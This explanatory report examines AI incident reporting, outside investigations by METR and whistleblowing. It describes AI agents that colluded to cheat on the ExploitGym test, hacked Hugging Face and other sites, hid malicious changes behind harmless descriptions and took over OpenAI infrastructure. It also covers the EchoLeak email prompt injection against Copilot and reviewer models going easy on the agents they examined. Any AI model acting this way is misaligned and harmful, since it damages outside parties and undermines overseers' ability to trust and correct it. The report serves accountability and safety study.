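Health care also tried to learn from aviation, but Carl Macrae, a safety researcher who had studied how airlines investigate close calls, thought it had learned the wrong lesson. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), he argued that health care had focused on collecting as many reports as possible and had done too little with them. Hospitals treated a large number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture, and some used the counts to measure how safe they were, though counts of voluntary reports can't measure safety. Airlines got more out of their reports because specialists looked for the few that revealed a new risk, investigated those and made sure somebody acted.

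In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If a reporting office receives all of these reports and has only a few investigators, it will give most of them a category and a number for an annual chart without investigating them.

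Near misses are still worth collecting because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. A developer's agents may produce thousands of minor oddities, though, and an office that collected all of them would learn less than one that asked only for the surprising ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or shows that a safeguard has failed. Officials could drop a type of event from the list once they understand it. Companies could include less urgent events in periodic reports, where they might group similar cases without naming anyone.

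Keeping learning separate from punishment also helps. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely manage both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. They suggest running several systems, each with one purpose. Organisations would be legally required to report serious harm to a regulator, while near misses and puzzling behaviour would go to a body that, like NASA, has no power to penalise anyone. But there can be too many systems. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

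### What AI incident databases can and can't show

Public databases list thousands of AI failures. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI incidents monitor. They rely on press articles, other public information and voluntary submissions, and their editors or software sort the cases by features such as the industry, the kind of harm and whether the system was already in use. This is enough to show that a kind of harm keeps occurring, and to warn a company that is about to make a mistake others have made.

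The databases rarely show why a system failed, because journalists seldom have the logs. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed this to "distributional bias", roughly meaning skewed data. That may be right, but the public record can't show whether the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had made the problem worse. Similarly, two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle could end up in the same category even if they would need different repairs, because the vehicle failed to react to sudden braking in one and misread a stop sign in the other.

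Automatic sorting can go wrong in more basic ways. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, a machine-written entry in the monitor, describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents breached outside companies' systems. The software still filed the case as a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had occurred. Its explanation refers only to an article about future dangers, so it seems to have classified the article instead of the events. A researcher who counted only incidents would miss the best-documented AI break-in of the year.

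Croxton and colleagues think the cases that reach the press are probably a small fraction of the total. Press coverage is likely to over-represent embarrassing failures in public products, and it will rarely include strange behaviour inside a developer's own network unless the developer discloses it.

### What companies would have to keep

Even a well-designed report is no help if the evidence is gone. Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should put in every report from what it should store in case an investigator asks. A report should identify the exact versions of the model and the software around it, and the settings needed to run it again. It should also name the tools the agent could use and what they allowed it to do. Redacted logs would show what happened without exposing users' private information.

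The developer should store the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers so investigators can put events in order. It should also record what changed in each new version, in training and in the surrounding software. Investigators would need to know how the agent got access to each tool, including whose credentials it used, and the tool's state before and after the agent used it.

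The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why this matters. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and its public notices describe what could happen, but not whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as foreign and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the reasoning logs and the details of the patch to settle this. The answer would help investigators judge whether a differently worded email might still get past the patch.

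Storing everything is expensive and bad for privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period and extending it for risky uses or open investigations. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when someone had broken its rules. Some customers can arrange for a developer to keep nothing. Thirty days may be enough for an ordinary complaint, but it is too short for an anomaly whose importance becomes clear only later. OpenAI staff first saw the agents' message board around 26 May, and the company connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, about 55 days later. If OpenAI had deleted its internal test logs after a month, the earliest notes would have been gone before anyone knew to look for them.

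Investigators may need to rerun the model to establish a cause, because logs alone may not be enough. Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access for this in advance, either on their own premises or through a restricted connection. A government office that receives a four-item form has no such access, and often has no staff who could use it.

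## Outside investigators: what independence requires

To find out why a model misbehaved, an investigator must be able to run the model, read the logs and question the staff, without sharing the company's interest in an early answer. Aviation has had such investigators for decades. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of the wreckage and recordings, and it is independent of both the airline and the regulator. AI developers have so far relied on outsiders they invite.

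### How an accident investigation board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency with about 400 staff. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because an investigator may have to conclude that the government's own rules contributed to a crash. Its investigators can enter premises, inspect equipment and subpoena documents and witnesses, but they can't fine anyone or write regulations. The Board makes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days but may reject.

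Under the international rules for civil aviation, an accident investigation exists to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law supports this by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Police, prosecutors and regulators can still pursue whoever was at fault, but they have to build their own case.

The Board still needs the company's help, because often only the manufacturer's engineers understand the machine, so it makes the company a "party" to the investigation. The engineers help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the Board's own staff write the analysis, and lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. Parties must also leave public statements about the cause to the Board. In April 2018 the Board removed the carmaker Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California because the company had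 released details that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

This removes much of the pressure for a quick explanation. The Board usually publishes a preliminary report within weeks, which gives facts but no cause, and then takes a year or two to finish the final report.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The next day the city's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been hard to avoid with or without a human driver, and that Uber was probably not at fault.

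The NTSB's final report, published 20 months later, gave a very different account. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but delayed braking for one second because Uber had built in a pause to prevent sharp braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

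The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also asked why Uber had depended so heavily on her attention. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, and Uber had done little to counter this. Months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video recordings of operators. The division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The Board attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

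Even this inquiry put the most junior person first, which is a fair criticism, but the Board addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies, and none simply told operators to be more careful. Separately, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

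Like OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, Uber had switched off a safeguard for a test and was not using a means of monitoring that it had. The NTSB could examine those choices whether or not Uber wanted it to.

### METR's proposal and OpenAI's seven questions

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, METR proposed a way to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted developers to log every case of serious misbehaviour by agents and thoroughly investigate the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth, and could interview the developer's staff.

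The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on a much smaller inquiry with seven questions, six of which closely matched questions in the proposal. OpenAI left out most of the proposal's other questions.

| What METR's proposal would ask | Could investigators examine it at OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what instructions? | Yes |
| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning change? | Yes |
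| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes |
| Did separate copies of the model work together? | Yes |
| Does the incident belong to a broader pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done worse in other circumstances? | No |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | No |
| Would the planned remedy address the cause? | No |

OpenAI therefore let outsiders establish what had happened, but not why its training had produced agents that would do it. Without knowing why, nobody can predict when it would happen again.

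OpenAI itself added the seventh question, whether the nature of the test, ExploitGym, had contributed. It was worth answering, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. But it is the only question on the list about a cause other than the agents' reasoning, and it concerns a test built by people outside OpenAI.

There was a reasonable case for starting with a small inquiry, since a full one could take months. But OpenAI did not commit to a fuller one afterwards.

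### Six days on the premises

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them two days, from the evening of 29 July, then invited them back for two days in early August and two in mid-August. According to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

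The outside investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they had no direct access to the company's systems. They also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Shutting down the model was a sensible containment measure, but it ruled out the experiments most likely to reveal what triggered the behaviour.

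OpenAI formally set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. That period included 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI's staff investigated alerts but the tests continued. The investigators could not assess the decisions made on those days because OpenAI had excluded its own response from the inquiry.

The evidence improved with each visit. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that works for finding the attack but is poorly suited to finding what led up to it. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300, allowing for overlap. Cotra told the Times that the team's view had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that some of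 the main ideas had become clear only on the last day. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as OpenAI originally planned, METR would have published a worse explanation, perhaps without realising it.

METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of large joint projects to cheat on the test, and that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR's account was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's, published the same day, was 37 pages and covered a much longer period.

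### Using a participant to examine the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. One person working full time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

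These agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had attached a harmless-looking description to a malicious change it wanted Hugging Face to accept, and the reviewing model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told the Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

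METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but said it might not have noticed one. This is a serious weakness, because the method is least reliable when models are deliberately covering for one another, which is when an investigation matters most. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong asked, in response to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, whether the team could have used another company's model. That would have reduced the risk of the model sympathising with those it was investigating, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

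### How the next invitation affects this report

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, which are probably the most relevant to the cause.

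METR describes another influence in a footnote. Its work depends on good relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that what they wrote might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

An investigator may soften her findings even if she is neither greedy nor timid. Suppose she expects to carry out ten more inquiries at a company, and a blunt sentence would raise the chance of losing all of them by ten percentage points. On average, she would lose one inquiry by writing it. She softens the sentence because a whole inquiry is probably worth more to the public. The same reasoning then applies to the next blunt sentence. Refusing payment doesn't help, because she still depends on the company for access.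 An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, since an airline can't refuse to be investigated.

METR deserves credit for disclosing that the investigators softened some passages. Few consultants would have disclosed it. But readers still can't tell which passages were softened.

### Was it independent?

The critics include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that did the work. He told the Times that the inquiry had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He would have prioritised the later episode in which agents took over much of OpenAI's own infrastructure, because investigators could learn more from it about how serious the problem was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI had gained the publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, since it could edit the result and decline to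 invite anyone next time. The commenter asked for "NTSB-level access" and, failing that, laws forcing companies to grant it.

Developers usually object that outside investigators would see trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied in the Times that inspectors already have access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

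The best argument on the other side is that the investigators, who could read the agents' own reasoning, were able to show that July's explanation of the motive was mostly wrong. The law did not require OpenAI to let them in, and METR found OpenAI's staff forthcoming at a very busy time. Another LessWrong reader thought the result had many limits but was "much better" than a company's account alone. OpenAI told the Times that the collaboration set an important precedent.

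Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. The investigators seem to have been largely free to draw their own conclusions from the evidence, but OpenAI decided which questions they could use it to answer. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but provides almost none about OpenAI.

A company that invites its investigators also chooses which incidents they see. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in September 2026, mentions that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters reported them.

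### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic engaged METR to investigate the cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The terms were broader than OpenAI's. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could agree to extend it.

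The arrangement exposed an error before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic's staff had to assemble a complete set of records for someone else. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had relied on an AI agent and had missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and in it they found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case as serious.

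In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, desks and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. METR may publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

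Only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

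Even METR has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If Anthropic ran its technical investigation of an incident through lawyers, as companies often do, the exclusion of privileged information could prevent METR from seeing the company's own findings about the cause.

### What deeper access has produced

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. In October and November 2026 it published another review, for which it had little access, and two reports for which it had a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing.

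Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

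The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, since investigators who see more secrets will have more to leave out. A better measure is whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also thought the public risk report understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this in the same month that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when an unfavourable finding was especially unwelcome.

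Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a safety concern that deserves to be taken seriously, but outsiders can't judge it. A company under NTSB investigation doesn't have the final say over what is published. US law generally protects trade secrets that the Board obtains, but lets the Board publish them when health or safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to object.

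Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. METR also relies on AI companies for access and computing power, although it is funded by donations and takes no fees.

These reviews covered risk and the pace of research, not the break-ins. When they were published, the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents was separate. The first eight weeks of that inquiry were ending at about that time, and METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The best test of Anthropic's terms will be whether METR can explain how training produced the behaviour, a question it was not allowed to investigate at OpenAI.

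### Laws that require an audit

Some states have begun to replace invitations with legal duties. Illinois went first with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. New York had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence.

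Illinois requires the auditor to know the field, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has much the same reason to be tactful as METR had.

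Auditors get better access than at OpenAI. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state may not get much more, because no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). The developer only has to keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

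The larger limitation is that the auditor checks the developer against a safety framework the developer wrote for itself. An auditor could fault OpenAI for leaving the ExploitGym tests unmonitored only if OpenAI's framework had promised monitoring, so a developer that promises less can pass more easily. Audits also happen once a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An audit might well have revealed that nobody was watching the tests, which would have been valuable in June 2026, but audits aren't designed to explain a break-in.

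Two California laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary system of state approval. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes strict independence rules, under which auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry can't "simply grade its own homework". Developers can still assess themselves for now, because neither law requires them to hire an auditor, though hiring one may reduce their liability. An executive order later that month raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier developers, which would be much closer to bank supervision.

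UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with the White House to conduct independent evaluations. Evaluating a model before an incident is useful, but like an audit, it is not an accident investigation.

### What an AI accident board would need

None of these arrangements gives anyone the right to enter a developer's offices after an incident. A board modelled on the NTSB would have that right. It could order the company to preserve the model in a form that investigators can run, choose its own dates and questions, and examine the company's response as well as the agents' behaviour. It would investigate only a few cases a year, and could choose them based on what might be learned from them.

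Some parts of the NTSB's approach would transfer badly to AI. Twenty months is an acceptable wait for a report on a car, but an AI developer may have replaced the model under investigation several times by then. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an inquiry, and an AI board would have to do so routinely. The board would also compete for specialists with companies that pay far more than a government can, so it would probably have to borrow people from organisations like METR and engineers from the developer, as the NTSB does from the parties to its investigations. Politicians, as well as companies, can compromise a board's independence.

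Investigators with legal powers would also still need to know what to look for. A subpoena for everything about the attack on Hugging Face might not have uncovered the team that had seen the message board in May unless somebody who knew about it had mentioned it. METR's inquiries depend even more on such people. In October, OpenAI dismissed one of METR's contacts at the company, and the two sides describe the case very differently.

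## Why people stay silent, and what happens to those who speak

Investigators depend on employees to report what they have seen. Workplace research suggests that people often stay silent, even when they think the matter is important.

### Why a low error count can be a bad sign

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She had expected units with good leaders and good working relationships to make fewer errors. Her explanation is that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, the willingness to report may matter more.

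Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and it quotes a nurse who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson calls the climate in the open units psychological safety, which roughly means that people don't expect to be humiliated or punished for admitting a mistake or asking a question. Because she found these differences between units of the same hospital, she attributes them to small work groups rather than to the culture of the whole organisation. Teams within one AI company could likewise differ in how readily they report oddities.

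Suppose two units each make 20 drug errors a month. Staff in the first report 15 of them, and staff in the second report four. A director who sees only the number of reports will praise the second unit's manager and ask the first unit's manager what is going wrong, so staff in the first unit will probably start to report less.

Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations. The better-led units might, for example, have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. But the finding is a good reason not to treat a low count as proof of safety, whether in a hospital or an AI developer's internal reporting channel.

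### What employees keep from their managers

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals to find out what people hold back (*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 2003). Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Some of the others could discuss a specific task or project but not a wider problem with the organisation.

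They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. One man at a nonprofit said staff generally didn't tell the project directors about "holes in the research process". Most people gave more than one reason for their silence.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 who mentioned it |
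|---|---|
| Inexperience or a junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| A belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

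Fear of punishment comes fairly low on this list. A rule against managers dismissing people who raise concerns doesn't stop colleagues from finding them tiresome. Milliken and her colleagues think that being labelled this way can do lasting damage, because people lose the trust and informal help they need to do their jobs well, and their poor results then seem to confirm the label.

Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 believed that others knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to someone else. One woman decided not to complain because the boss had told a colleague who complained, "you got what you deserved." A manager's response to one complaint can therefore influence whether many other people speak up.

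These employees were all connected with part-time business courses at one large urban university, and people who study management in the evenings may worry about their careers more than most. The interviewers also asked about any occasion in the current job, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that people usually stay silent. Later research used stronger methods. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Morrison and two other researchers found that feeling powerless plays a key part in employees' silence.

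### Why an unexplained anomaly is the hardest thing to raise

An engineer who notices that agents are leaving odd files in a package store has much less to show a manager than an accountant who finds forged invoices. She can't say what the files mean or whether they matter. A senior colleague may have a simple explanation that makes her look foolish, and if people take her seriously, they may have to stop a test that her team has spent weeks preparing. Nearly every reason for staying silent in the table applies more strongly to her than to the accountant.

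Good judgement doesn't protect an engineer's reputation. Suppose she speaks up only when there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, which is enough to justify an inquiry even for a firm that would bear only a tenth of the damage. The chance that her first five warnings are all false alarms is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so most engineers who follow this sensible rule will raise five false alarms before they are right once. If she stays silent and the fault appears later, nobody needs to know that she suspected it.

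People find it easier to stay silent about a problem when others have seen it too. When a whole team sees the same strange behaviour, each member may assume that somebody else has reported it, or take the others' calm as a sign that it is normal. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI after staff saw the agents' message board in late May 2026.

### What AI company staff think of their reporting channels

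There is little good data on whether people at AI companies feel able to report concerns. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how it worked. Another expected using it to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. This fits the finding that people worry about their standing at least as much as their jobs. The interviews can't show how common such distrust is, and people who agree to talk to campaigners may be more worried than their colleagues.

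An anonymous survey may eventually provide better numbers. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what makes people reluctant to speak and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and a few trivial questions about working life at these companies help AIWI filter out impostors. But the people most afraid to speak may not trust the survey, in which case the results would understate the problem.

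*Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) found that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had not, but planned to share more. OpenAI's policy covers concerns about AI safety, forbids retaliation, and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. Since April 2024, employees have also been able to report anonymously at any hour. This is a good system on paper, but whether people use it depends on what they have seen happen to those who spoke up.

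### Andrew Harris's warnings at Microsoft

Andrew Harris had much better evidence than most people who raise a worry. As ProPublica reported in 2024, he was a security specialist at Microsoft who spent months investigating a 2016 break-in at another technology company. He found that the hackers might have used a weakness in a Microsoft product that let employees log on once to use many programs. Hackers who had got into an organisation's own servers could steal a secret key, forge proof of identity and enter its cloud accounts. They would look like legitimate users and leave almost no trace.

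Harris took this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company should fix. The centre declined to act because hackers would first have to break into a customer's server, which its staff regarded as the "security boundary". Microsoft had no formal definition of the term at the time. Former employees told ProPublica that the centre had too few people to handle the hundreds or even thousands of reports it received each month, and that staff learned to look for ways to mark a case "won't fix". They could close Harris's case this way without finding any error in his analysis.

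Harris then went to the team responsible for the product. "Everyone violently agreed with me that this is a huge issue," he said, but they opposed a quick fix just as strongly. Harris wanted to tell customers to turn off the single log-on until there was a permanent solution. He recalled a product manager objecting that a public warning would help hackers and that the change would annoy the federal government, from which Microsoft hoped to win a multibillion-dollar contract. Turning off the log-on would also have removed an advantage Microsoft had over a rival, Okta. Former staff of the response centre said product managers' pay depended on releasing new features, so they had little reason to hurry with repairs.

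An outside security firm publicly described the weakness in 2017, and Harris raised it again with the centre, the product team and his superiors, who referred him back to the centre. He persuaded the New York Police Department to turn off the feature. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian state hackers had used the same weakness to steal data from several US agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised its customers to turn off the feature.

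Some of this seems clearer in hindsight. Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had been reviewed several times and matched the industry consensus, and other security researchers were dismissive when they first heard of the weakness in 2017. Turning off the single log-on would have stopped government employees from using the smart cards that federal rules required. The weakness also played a part in only 15% of the 60 break-ins that Microsoft had identified by early 2021. Harris now works for a competitor, and the account of his conversations with managers is mainly his own. However, three former colleagues remember him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings.

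Even so, Microsoft could have told its customers about the weakness and let each of them choose, as the New York police did. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the company punished Harris. He got several hearings, but always from people whose workload or sales would suffer if they agreed with him. "There is no inspector general-type thing" at Microsoft, he said, meaning an independent office that could overrule them. Someone who had noticed only a few strange log-ons would have had an even weaker case than Harris, who could explain exactly how the attack would work and how to prevent it.

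### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A company can use financial pressure to keep former employees silent, even though it can no longer dismiss them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign very broad promises not to disclose information or criticise the company, a practice that became public in May 2024. Those who refused would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The promises had no end date and covered even criticism based only on public facts.

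Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much to keep the right to criticise a former employer, especially if they had only a suspicion to report. The agreements must also have made others' silence harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from one who had signed.

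OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. It had opened its anonymous reporting line in April, a month before the news broke. For a time, OpenAI invited employees to report problems internally while threatening their savings if they criticised it after leaving.

A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that became known as "Right to Warn". According to The Verge Today, the signatories wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, create a verifiably anonymous way to report issues, let current and former employees raise concerns in public, and not retaliate against those who do. They also argued that existing legal protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity.

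The exit agreements were relatively easy to fix because they were written documents that journalists could quote and OpenAI could withdraw. Informal pressures, such as a manager's irritation or a colleague's expectation of trouble, are harder to remove.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Two years later, the dispute was about what current employees could discuss with outside investigators. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and had argued internally that METR needed more access. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss this proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

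On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

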